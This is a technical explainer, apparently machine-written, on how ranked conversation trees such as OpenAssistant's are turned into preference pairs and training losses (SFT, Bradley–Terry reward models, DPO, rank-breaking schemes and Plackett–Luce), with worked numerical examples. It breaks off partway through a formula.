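# Turning ranked conversation trees into preference pairs and training objectives

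## Ranked conversation trees and the training methods that use them

A ranked conversation tree records a branching dialogue between a user and an AI assistant. It starts with one prompt and several assistant replies, which people have ranked by preference. The user may answer one or more of those replies, and each answer gets its own ranked replies. Developers use these trees to train language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

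A ranked conversation tree contains two kinds of training data. Any path through it is a conversation that a model can learn to imitate, and each group of ranked replies records which answers to the same message people preferred. An ordinary chat log has no such comparisons.

### The OpenAssistant format

A large public example is OpenAssistant, which collected conversation trees from more than 13,500 volunteers in 2023. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) gives every message one of two roles, prompter or assistant. A message can have several children, which are alternative next messages and always have the opposite role. A path from the opening prompt to any message is a *thread*, and everything in a thread before a given reply is that reply's *prefix*. Replies to the same message are *siblings* and share the same prefix. Every assistant reply has a rank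 among its siblings.

Volunteers saw the conversation up to that point and dragged the replies into order. Their instructions were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, not to judge by length, and to place an admission of ignorance below a correct answer but above an incorrect one. The project then merged several volunteers' rankings into one. The volunteers judged each reply as an answer to the message before it, so a high rank is not evidence about how the conversation went afterwards.

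OpenAssistant's final release, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, runs to 5 November 2023. Each message is a record with its own identifier, its parent's identifier, a text, a role and an integer rank, with 0 presumably marking the best reply. The data is available as nested trees or as a flat table, and the trees can be rebuilt from the table using the parent identifiers. The finished part contains 13,854 trees and 135,174 messages, a little under ten messages per tree.

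That size fits the project's settings. They changed during collection, but the late ones that Kilcher and colleagues list allow at most two replies to a message and one user follow-up per assistant reply, and they set a maximum depth of five and a target of nine messages. Depth counts messages from both roles, so five levels allow only two or three assistant turns, depending on whether the opening prompt counts as a level. A prompt with two replies, a follow-up to each, and two replies to each follow-up makes nine messages. The project also steered volunteers toward messages with fewer than two replies, which favoured adding replies to compare over extending a single line of conversation.

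Each reply could have only one follow-up, so the tree contains at most one sample of what a user might say next to that reply. Because the website handed out work one message at a time, the volunteer who wrote the follow-up may not have been the one who asked the original question.

### An example tree

A tree with somewhat more branching than those late settings allow is a better illustration. A prompt has four replies, A, B, C and D. The user's follow-up to A has replies E, F and G, the follow-up to E has replies H and I, and the follow-up to B has replies J and K. Each group of replies is listed from most to least preferred.

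| Comparison set | Prefix | Depth | Sibling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D | the prompt | 1 | 6 |
| E > F > G | the prompt, A, follow-up | 2 | 3 |
| H > I | the prompt, A, follow-up, E, follow-up | 3 | 1 |
| J > K | the prompt, B, follow-up | 2 | 1 |

A *comparison set* is all the ranked siblings at one point in the tree. From here on, *depth* counts only assistant turns, including the reply itself. A *branch* is a reply and everything that follows it, so the branch starting at A contains E, F, G, H and I.

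The tree has 4 comparison sets and 11 replies. A set of $n$ replies gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the tree gives 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11 pairs. This equals the number of replies only by coincidence. More than half of the pairs come from the opening prompt.

Each ranking covers only one set of replies. E and J are both the assistant's second reply in their threads, but E answers a follow-up to A while J answers a follow-up to B, and nobody compared them. E's first place does not even show that it is better than K, since E's siblings may have been weak.

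### Which replies get a continuation

J and K exist only because someone continued the conversation from the second-best reply. OpenAssistant's design allowed this, and none of the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list makes a reply's continuation depend on its rank. LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, a page of the project's software documentation, lists "growing" and "ranking" as separate tree states, which suggests that many replies had follow-ups before their final rank was known.

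Most other multi-turn projects have continued the conversation from the reply the annotator chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes this as the traditional approach when annotators judge every reply. In Anthropic's early work, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers saw two replies at each assistant turn and chose the one to proceed with. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. Under this rule, the example tree would lose J and K, leaving 3 comparison sets, 9 replies and 10 pairs, and every assistant message inside a prefix would be a winner.

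This changes which situations end up in the data. For their helpfulness dataset, Bai and colleagues asked workers to choose the more helpful reply, so conversations tended to improve. For their red-teaming dataset, in which workers tried to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, they asked for the more harmful reply, and conversations tended to get worse. They believed this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others let annotators steer toward the more beneficial reply. That prevents the drift toward harm, but leaves the data with few conversations in which the assistant has to recover from its own poor answer.

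PRISM, a 2024 dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, used a variant of the same rule. Participants rated replies from up to four different models to their opening prompt. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, and participants rated two samples from it at each later turn. Comparisons at depth 1 are therefore mostly between different models, while deeper ones are between two samples from the same model.

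The follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), brought back 530 of those participants and had them send one opening prompt to four models. Even after choosing a favourite among the four replies, participants kept talking to all four models side by side, for about five turns, and then ranked the four conversations. In the example tree, this would amount to ranking the branches that start at A, B, C and D. Unlike the choice at the opening prompt, which compares siblings, the final ranking compares whole conversations in which the user's own messages also differ, so it is a different kind of evidence from an OpenAssistant rank.

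Some multi-turn datasets record less ranking information than either design. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has multi-turn conversations but collects preferences only on the last assistant turn, so each conversation is a single thread with one comparison at its end. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 annotators picked their favourite of four replies at each of two to four turns. This doesn't rank the other three replies. In the first comparison set of the example tree, picking A would show that A beats B, C and D, but not how C compares with D.

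### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest use of a tree is imitation. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) a developer takes an existing language model and trains it to reproduce chosen replies token by token. Write $x$ for the prefix, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the reply's tokens, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the model gives to the next token, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

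$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).
$$

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token of the reply. The prefix includes the user's messages as input, but developers normally *mask* the tokens in those messages, or leave them out of the sum, because the model is not meant to predict what users write. Kilcher and colleagues trained their models on OpenAssistant threads in this way.

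A thread usually contains several assistant replies, and Lambert describes two common ways to choose which ones to train on. One computes the loss only on the last assistant turn and treats everything earlier as context. The other masks only the user's turns and trains on every assistant reply. For the thread that ends at H, the first method trains on H alone, while the second trains on A, E and H.

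The SFT loss has no term for a worse reply. If a developer trains on the thread that ends at E, F and G have no effect. The ranking can affect training only when the developer chooses which threads to include.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry loss

To learn from the comparisons themselves, developers need to link rankings to something a model can compute. A *reward model* provides this link by reading a prefix $x$ and a reply $y$ and returning a score, $r(x, y)$. It is usually a language model with the part that predicts the next token replaced by a small layer that outputs a single number.

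The usual link between scores and preferences is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that the chance that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

$$
P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.
$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability: a difference of zero gives one half, and large positive differences approach one. To train the reward model, the developer makes the observed preferences as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred reply $y_w$ and rejected reply $y_l$ the loss is

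$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).
$$

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a person prefers A, and the loss is 0.37. The loss falls if training increases the difference, and rises to 1.17 if the scores are swapped.

The probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves them unchanged, and in a tree this holds separately for each prefix. Adding 10 to the scores of E, F and G while leaving A to D alone would not change the loss on sibling pairs. A single network produces all the scores, which may in practice keep them on a roughly common scale, but the loss does not require this. A higher score for E than for J is therefore weaker evidence than a higher score for E than for F.

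In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer then has the language model write new replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model toward higher scores. Kilcher and colleagues did this too, but their gains over SFT were less uniform than those OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT. They suspected this was because volunteers had written almost all of OpenAssistant's ranked replies, whereas the InstructGPT team had people rank the outputs of its own fine-tuned model. A reward model trained on human-written replies may score model-written ones inaccurately, though the OpenAssistant team did not test that explanation.

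### Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its short derivation shows why sibling replies are convenient data.

It starts from the goal of RLHF. The developer wants replies with high reward from a model $\pi$ that stays close to a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was after SFT. For one prefix $x$, the quantity to maximise is

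$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].
$$

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Now define a new distribution over replies, which takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward replies:

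$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.
$$

The *normalising term* $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the goal equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

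This result is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every reply anyone could write. But one can turn the equation around and solve it for the reward:

$$
r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).
$$

The awkward term depends on the prefix and not on the reply. Two siblings have the same prefix, hence the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference of their rewards. As Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, also show, the normalising term cancels in the subtraction. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the change in a reply's log-probability relative to the reference model. The DPO loss for a pair is then

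$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]\Big).
$$

It needs four numbers, all easy to compute: the probability of each of the two replies under the model in training and under the reference model.

DPO also uses less memory than classic RLHF, holding two models rather than four by Xiao and colleagues' count. Its drawback is that it learns from a fixed set of replies, while RLHF keeps generating new ones. In the 29 November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are simple.

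### One pair in numbers

Take E and F, whose shared prefix is the prompt, A and the user's follow-up to A. Let $\beta$ be 0.1. A reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is a large negative number even for a good reply. Suppose the values, partway through training, are these:

| Reply | Reference model | Model in training | Change | Change × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
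| E (preferred) | −42.0 | −40.0 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| F (rejected) | −40.0 | −43.0 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

The difference in the last column is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, when the two models were identical, the difference was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The reference model's higher probability for F didn't affect that starting loss, because DPO measures only how far each reply's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model.

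In the same example, if $\beta \log Z(x)$ were 0.7, the full rewards would be 0.9 for E and 0.4 for F, and the difference would still be 0.5. The probability of the prefix also cancels. Suppose a developer forgets to mask the prefix and adds up log-probabilities over the entire thread, and training has raised the log-probability of the shared messages by 1.5. The changes become +3.5 and −1.5, which are still 5.0 apart. The prefix's contribution to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, cancels as well. A pair of siblings therefore does not train the model to write A, although A still matters as context because the probabilities of E and F are conditional on it.

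The $\beta \log Z$ terms don't cancel in a comparison between E and J, because their prefixes, $x_E$ and $x_J$, differ. The difference $\beta \log Z(x_E) - \beta \log Z(x_J)$ remains in the formula, and nobody can compute it. Leaving it out would amount to assuming that it is zero.

Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it can stay the same even if the model becomes less likely to write the reply that people preferred. If the model in training gave E a log-probability of −44.0 and F one of −47.0, the changes from the reference model would be −2.0 and −7.0. These are still 5.0 apart, so the loss is still 0.47, even though both replies have become less likely. Lambert describes this as a known behaviour of DPO, in which the probabilities of both replies often fall and that of the rejected one falls further. It is unclear where the lost probability goes, but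 it may go to replies that appear nowhere in the tree.

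## Turning one ranking into pairs

Bradley–Terry and DPO losses work on pairs of replies, but a comparison set holds a ranking, and often several by different annotators. The project first has to merge the annotators' rankings into a single order. The developer then has to choose which pairs to take from that order and how much weight to give each.

### Merging several annotators' rankings

OpenAssistant's late settings required three rankings for each set of replies. Kilcher and colleagues merged them with a variant of *ranked pairs*, a voting method by Nicolaus Tideman. It works as follows:

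1. For every two replies, count how many annotators preferred each one.
2. Sort the winning results by their number of votes, largest first.
3. Go down the list and add each result to the order, skipping any that would close a cycle with the results already there.
4. Take out the reply that no remaining reply beats, put it next in the final ranking, and repeat.

Suppose seven annotators rank replies A, B, C and D from the example tree. Three choose A > B > C > D, two choose B > C > A > D, and two choose C > A > B > D.

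| Result | Votes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A > D, B > D and C > D | 7–0 each | Add |
| A > B | 5–2 | Add |
| B > C | 5–2 | Add |
| C > A | 4–3 | Skip, because A > B > C is already in place |

The merged order is A > B > C > D. Each annotator gave a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences among A, B and C form a cycle, which the method breaks by ignoring the weakest majority.

The merged order puts A above C, although four of the seven annotators preferred C. A training pair made from those two ranks goes against the majority. The ranks also don't record the size of each majority. Annotators preferred A to B by 5–2 and C to D unanimously, but both pairs are one rank apart.

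This matters because the Bradley–Terry model describes how *often* people prefer one reply to another. Fitting it to all 21 votes among A, B and C gives scores of about 0.19, 0 and −0.19. Those scores imply a 59% chance that a person prefers A to C, so the three replies are nearly level. If the developer trains on the merged order alone, every copy of the pair A > C has the same label, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. A developer who still has the individual rankings can avoid this by making pairs from each annotator's ranking separately.

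Suppose three annotators rank three replies, and the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every majority in the cycle must be 2–1. If all three annotators had put A above B, then everyone who put B above C would also have put A above C, and C could not beat A. Because the margins are equal, the cycle cannot be resolved from the votes, and the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. Cycles cannot arise under OpenAssistant's late limit of two replies to a message. The merge is then a simple majority vote, which loses only the difference between 3–0 and 2–1.

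*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark and a training set for Chinese reward models, handled cycles differently. Annotators compared five replies to each prompt in five overlapping groups of three. The software draws an arrow for every judged preference and merges all the replies in a cycle into a single tied group, repeating this until no cycles remain. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking with ties.

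In the seven-vote example, A, B and C would be tied above D. That leaves three pairs, all unanimous, and no training signal where people disagreed. The algorithm doesn't weigh majorities. Each judgment gets its own arrow, so one dissenting annotator is enough to tie two replies. Conflicts were common. The conflict ratio between the original judgments and the final rankings was 20% for human annotators on prompts from public datasets and 22% on real users' instructions. For GPT-4o, which judged the same material, the ratios were 26% and 32%.

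### Four ways to expand an order

Once there is a single order, a developer can take different sets of pairs from it.

| Scheme | Pairs from A > B > C > D | Count | Count for $n$ replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | A>B, A>C, A>D, B>C, B>D, C>D | 6 | $n(n-1)/2$ |
| Neighbours only | A>B, B>C, C>D | 3 | $n-1$ |
| Best against the rest | A>B, A>C, A>D | 3 | $n-1$ |
| Best and worst against the rest | A>B, A>C, A>D, B>D, C>D | 5 | $2n-3$ |

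With two replies, every scheme gives the same single pair. With three, every pair includes the best or the worst reply, so the last scheme is the same as using all pairs. Nine replies give 36 pairs in total, of which 8 are between neighbours, 8 include the best reply, and 15 include the best or the worst.

Kilcher and colleagues used all pairs for OpenAssistant's reward models, following OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT on rankings of four to nine replies in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

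Pairing only the best reply with each of the others suits projects that asked annotators only for the best one. For example, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the paper on DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed raters an unfinished dialogue and several possible next messages, and asked them to pick the best. They then paired the chosen message with each of the others. Most often there were four options, which gave three pairs per choice.

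Sparrow's training added a *distractor* to each of these pairs, a random reply from elsewhere in the data that the chosen reply also had to beat. No rater had judged that comparison, but Glaese and colleagues included it to help the reward model penalise off-topic answers. Raters could also mark every option as bad, and training then pushed the scores of all those options below zero. This gave the scores a common reference point across prompts, which sibling pairs alone cannot provide.

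### What each scheme assumes about annotators

Annotators make mistakes, and they also disagree for good reasons. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If that rate holds for the average pair in a ranking of four replies, a second labeller would reverse between one and two of the six pairs.

Confusing two replies of similar quality is probably the easiest mistake. Suppose the correct order is A > B > C > D and an annotator swaps two neighbours. The table shows how many training pairs are wrong as a result.

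| Scheme | Swap of A and B | Swap of B and C | Swap of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Neighbours only | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Best against the rest | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Best and worst against the rest | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Using only neighbouring pairs assumes that annotators make fine distinctions reliably. It keeps the hardest comparisons, drops easy ones such as A > D, and relies on the model learning the easy ones by chaining the hard ones. Using all pairs assumes that every comparison is equally trustworthy, but the easy comparisons reduce the influence of mistakes in the hard ones.

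If the developer uses only the pairs that the best reply wins, the order of the other replies has no effect. That protects against noise in the lower ranks, but a wrong choice of the best reply corrupts a third of the pairs, and the model never learns that C is better than D. Adding the pairs that the worst reply loses assumes that annotators recognise the best and worst replies and are least reliable in the middle.

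Statisticians have studied the same problem under the name *rank breaking*. They ask whether a method is *consistent*, meaning that its estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of rankings grows. The answer depends on the noise assumed in the rankings. One common assumption is the Plackett–Luce model, in which an annotator picks the best reply, then the best of those left, and so on. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves which sets of pairs are consistent under this model. These sets are built from blocks, each of which pairs the reply at one position with every reply below it. Different blocks can have different weights, but all the pairs within a block must have the same weight.

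Using all pairs meets this condition, and so does using only the best reply's wins, which make up the first block. Using neighbour pairs fails because it takes only one pair from each block. Using the best and worst against the rest also fails when there are four or more replies. It keeps B > D but leaves out B > C, which belongs to the same block.

The error in neighbour pairs can be seen with three replies, A, B and C, for which $e^{r}$, the exponential of the true score, is 4, 2 and 1. People prefer A to C 80% of the time. But in the most likely ranking, A > B > C, A and C are not neighbours, so their comparison is left out. When they are neighbours, A comes first only 73% of the time, so the neighbour pairs make the gap between A and C look smaller than it is.

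Under the other noise models that the 2018 paper covers, the only consistent scheme is to use all pairs with equal weight. The best-against-the-rest scheme therefore depends more on Plackett–Luce being right. Using all pairs is safe when the ranking is complete, and *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) shows that the error bounds are then comparable to those of a method that uses the whole ranking at once. If the data has ties or unranked replies, the ranking is only a partial order, and weighting all the available pairs equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes, according to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016).

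These theorems are about many rankings of the same few items. In a conversation tree, each set of replies has only a handful of rankings, and a reward model has to generalise from one set to the next. So the results are more useful for identifying possible bias than for predicting which reward model will be most accurate.

### Correlated pairs and InstructGPT's grouped batches

The six pairs from a ranking of four replies overlap as evidence, because A > B and B > C together imply A > C. Six independent yes-or-no answers could come out in 64 ways, but four replies have only 24 possible orders, and the other 40 combinations all contain a cycle. The six pairs therefore carry at most as much information as 4.6 independent ones. For nine replies, the 36 pairs carry at most as much as about 18.

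The standard pairwise loss does not account for this, because it adds up the pairs as though each comparison came from a different person judging different replies. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) extracts pairs that are independent under Plackett–Luce by using each item in at most one pair, for example comparing A with B and C with D. This yields only two pairs from four replies, and developers of reward models have generally preferred to keep the other pairs and manage the overlap.

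The overlap caused a problem in training InstructGPT's reward model. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, as if they were independent examples. After a single pass, the model had *overfitted*, meaning it had learned the particular training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

They traced this to repetition. A reply in a ranking of $K$ replies appears in $K-1$ pairs, so after shuffling it can contribute to $K-1$ separate updates of the model. With nine replies, that is up to eight updates per reply in a single pass. The labels repeat too, because the best reply wins every pair it appears in and the worst loses every one. The model can therefore reduce its loss by memorizing those texts instead of learning why people preferred one to the other. Ouyang and colleagues also found that training the reward model for more than one pass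 over the data quickly made it worse.

Their solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The model scores each of the $K$ replies once, the software computes the loss for every pair from those scores, and the prompt contributes to one update. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}.
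$$

The sum runs over all pairs in which $y_w$ ranks above $y_l$, so it excludes ties. A batch held 64 prompts and therefore up to 2,304 comparisons. The reward model no longer overfitted in the single pass, and Ouyang and colleagues report much better validation accuracy but don't quantify the gain.

Grouping keeps a reply from reappearing in later updates, and averaging gives each prompt equal weight. Without averaging, a prompt with nine replies would count for 36 pairs and a prompt with four for only 6.

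In a conversation tree, the natural group is a comparison set. For the example tree, the effect of averaging is large:

| Comparison set | Pairs | Share of the loss if every pair counts equally | Share with averaging | Weight of one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D | 6 | 55% | 25% | 1/6 |
| E > F > G | 3 | 27% | 25% | 1/3 |
| H > I | 1 | 9% | 25% | 1 |
| J > K | 1 | 9% | 25% | 1 |

Averaging moves weight from the opening prompt to later turns because the later sets are smaller. It also makes the model more sensitive to errors in small sets. If the annotators ranked H and I in the wrong order, that mistake weighs six times as much as a mistake about B and C. By the information argument, a ranking of four replies is worth more than one comparison but less than six, so its total weight should probably fall between the two. Averaging makes no difference in late OpenAssistant trees,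 because every set has one pair, with a weight of 1.

Grouping needs all the replies to a prompt to fit into the same batch, and long replies may not. Wen and colleagues fill each batch greedily and move any replies that don't fit to the next one. Suppose A and B fit and C and D don't. Training then uses A > B in one batch and C > D in the next, and skips the four pairs that cross between them. Wen and colleagues chose to lose these comparisons rather than repeat replies across batches, citing InstructGPT's overfitting. They also added a penalty on the square of each score, which keeps scores close to zero. Their ablations (experiments that remove or change one ingredient at a time) concern how they produced the labels, so they give no separate evidence for this way of batching.

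With many more replies, there are too many pairs to manage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 512 replies for each of 800 training prompts, scored by reward models instead of people. The experiment uses every pair for sets of up to 32 replies and a random sample of 16 pairs per reply for larger sets. For 512 replies, this means 8,192 of the 130,816 possible pairs. Because each pair contains two replies, each reply in a sampled set appears in about 32 pairs on average, however large the set is. With 64 or more replies, training on these pairs led to better choices among new replies than training on each score separately, under all three reward models in the experiment. Human-ranked trees are always far smaller, but the sampling rule would also work for a tree that a developer had extended with model-written replies.

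### Experiments on pair selection

The most direct comparison of pairing schemes on human-ranked dialogue comes from role play, in which a model speaks as a given character. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) generated five candidate replies per conversational turn and had trained annotators rank them. They then trained reward models from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of pairs from this kind of ranking: adjacent replies only (4 pairs per ranking), the best and worst replies each paired with every other reply (7), and all pairs (10). They used the standard Bradley–Terry loss and the same training settings each time.

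Training on neighbour pairs did not converge reliably, and the resulting models often misordered replies that were far apart in the ranking. The other two schemes did better. With all pairs, performance rose steadily for two passes over the data and declined a little in the third. With best and worst against the rest, it improved early and then fluctuated.

Ding and colleagues attribute the failure of neighbour pairs to a weak training signal, since every comparison is between replies of similar quality. A simple count supports this. At the start of training, when all the scores are about equal, each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by the same amount. With neighbour pairs, a middle reply wins once and loses once, so its pushes cancel. With five replies, the top reply is pushed up by 1 of the 4 neighbour pairs, by 4 of the 10 pairs when all are used, and by 4 of the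 7 when the best and worst are each compared with the rest. The last figure fits that scheme's early gain.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the kind of pair from the effect of the number of pairs. Using only neighbour pairs gives less than half as many comparisons per ranking as using all pairs, and settings that suit one scheme may not suit another. The experiment also leaves out Sparrow's scheme of pairing only the best reply with the rest. The curves come from one domain, where judgments of tone and character are unusually subjective. Neighbour pairs might do better where annotators can check which of two similar answers is correct.

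In the same study, Ding and colleagues removed examples with uncertain labels by majority vote and a second check, then retrained with both of the better schemes. Training became more stable and validation performance rose for both. With all pairs, the decline in the third pass went away, which suggests that noise had caused it, at least in part. They then asked several experts to re-examine the uncertain cases. Ranking all five replies was hard even for experienced annotators, so the experts confirmed only the best and worst reply in each group and dropped the undecided cases. Adding the confirmed cases back to the cleaned all-pairs data improved the model again.

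The finished reward model, RoleRM, picked the better of two replies 88% of the time on the team's own benchmark, compared with 71% for the strongest open model they tested. That result can't be credited to the pairing, because the team had added a lot of other training data by then.

Wen and colleagues also found that filtering inconsistent labels improved a reward model's agreement with people. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of replies to a prompt, then used a reward model trained on human judgments to filter those comparisons into a consistent order. On the pairs from public prompts in their benchmark, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's raw comparisons agreed with people 77.8% of the time, and one trained on the filtered comparisons agreed 83.7% of the time. On real users' instructions, agreement rose from 74.3% to 82.1%.

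Two other studies from 2025 looked at how much of a ranking to use when training the language model itself. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) varied both the number of replies and the number of top ranks used in the loss, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With five replies, using the top two ranks worked best, so adding more ranks did not always help. The paper suggests that using more of the ranking makes training depend more on high-quality data, which would follow if annotators order the weaker replies less reliably. Its loss works on ranked choices rather than separate pairs, so it isn't a direct test of the schemes above, but its result is consistent with the case for dropping comparisons in the lower ranks.

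Many developers who train with DPO keep only one pair per prompt, usually the replies with the highest and lowest rewards from a reward model. *DCRM* (2025) points out that these two replies may also differ in ways unrelated to quality, such as length or style, and that the model may learn those differences too. It scores each pair by its reward gap relative to how different the two texts are, and finds that training sets with higher scores tend to produce better models. It then selects the highest-scoring pair from all the available replies. A developer could apply the same idea to a ranked tree, but would need a reward model to measure the gap, because ranks show only which reply is better.

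## Losses that use the whole ranking

A developer can also train on the whole ranking without splitting it into pairs. A *listwise loss* is a single number that depends on all the replies in a comparison set at once. Most listwise losses start from the Plackett–Luce model, an assumption about annotators that also underlies many theorems on rank breaking.

### The Plackett–Luce likelihood

The model builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best remaining reply. At each stage, the chance of picking a reply is proportional to the exponential of its score. For replies $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to the prefix $x$, listed from best to worst, the probability of the whole order is

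$$
P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.
$$

The product has $K-1$ factors because the last choice has only one option. With two replies, the product is the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Suppose a reward model scores E, F and G at 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The chance that E comes first is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. The chance that F then beats G is 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. The full order E > F > G therefore has probability 0.486.

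The all-pairs loss uses a different number. The three pairwise probabilities are 0.731 for E > F, 0.881 for E > G and 0.731 for F > G, and their product is 0.471. The two numbers look close, but only the first comes from a probability distribution over rankings:

| Order | Plackett–Luce | Product of the three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| E > F > G | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| E > G > F | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| F > E > G | 0.216 | 0.173 |
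| F > G > E | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| G > E > F | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| G > F > E | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.873 |

The missing 0.127 is the total probability of the two cycles, one of which is E > F, F > G and G > E. Multiplying the pair probabilities as if the pairs were independent gives these cycles some probability, although no ranking can contain one.

The Bradley–Terry probability is still correct for each pair taken alone. E is above G in three of the six orders, and the Plackett–Luce probabilities of those three orders add up to 0.881, exactly the Bradley–Terry value. The all-pairs loss therefore still recovers the true scores given enough rankings, even though the pairs overlap.

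The two losses also push the scores differently. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, the Plackett–Luce loss for three replies pushes the best up by 0.67, the middle one up by 0.17 and the worst down by 0.83. Summing the pairwise loss over the three pairs gives +1, 0 and −1. The Plackett–Luce imbalance grows with the length of the list, because the worst reply is among the replies not chosen at every stage. With nine replies, the loss pushes the best up by 0.89 and the worst down by 1.83. This imbalance can be a problem if annotators order the weaker replies carelessly.

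Plackett–Luce also assumes that the odds between two replies don't depend on which others are in the set. Suppose E and F have equal scores, so each has a one-half chance of ranking first, and a developer adds a near-copy of F with the same score. Plackett–Luce now gives each of the three replies a one-third chance. But an annotator who preferred E to F would presumably also prefer E to the copy, so E's true chance should stay close to one half. Several samples from one language model can easily include near-copies.

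### The full ranking against its pairs

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two approaches mathematically. One chooses the reward parameters that make the observed rankings most probable under the Plackett–Luce model. The other splits each ranking into all its pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, as the InstructGPT team did.

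They make the strong assumptions that the rankings follow Plackett–Luce and that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and reply, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model. They also assume that the features and weights have bounded size and that $K$ is small, since people struggle to compare more than a handful of items.

Under these assumptions, both estimators approach the true weights as the number of rankings $n$ grows. For the all-pairs estimator, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and provided that the compared replies differ in every relevant direction, the error is at most

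$$
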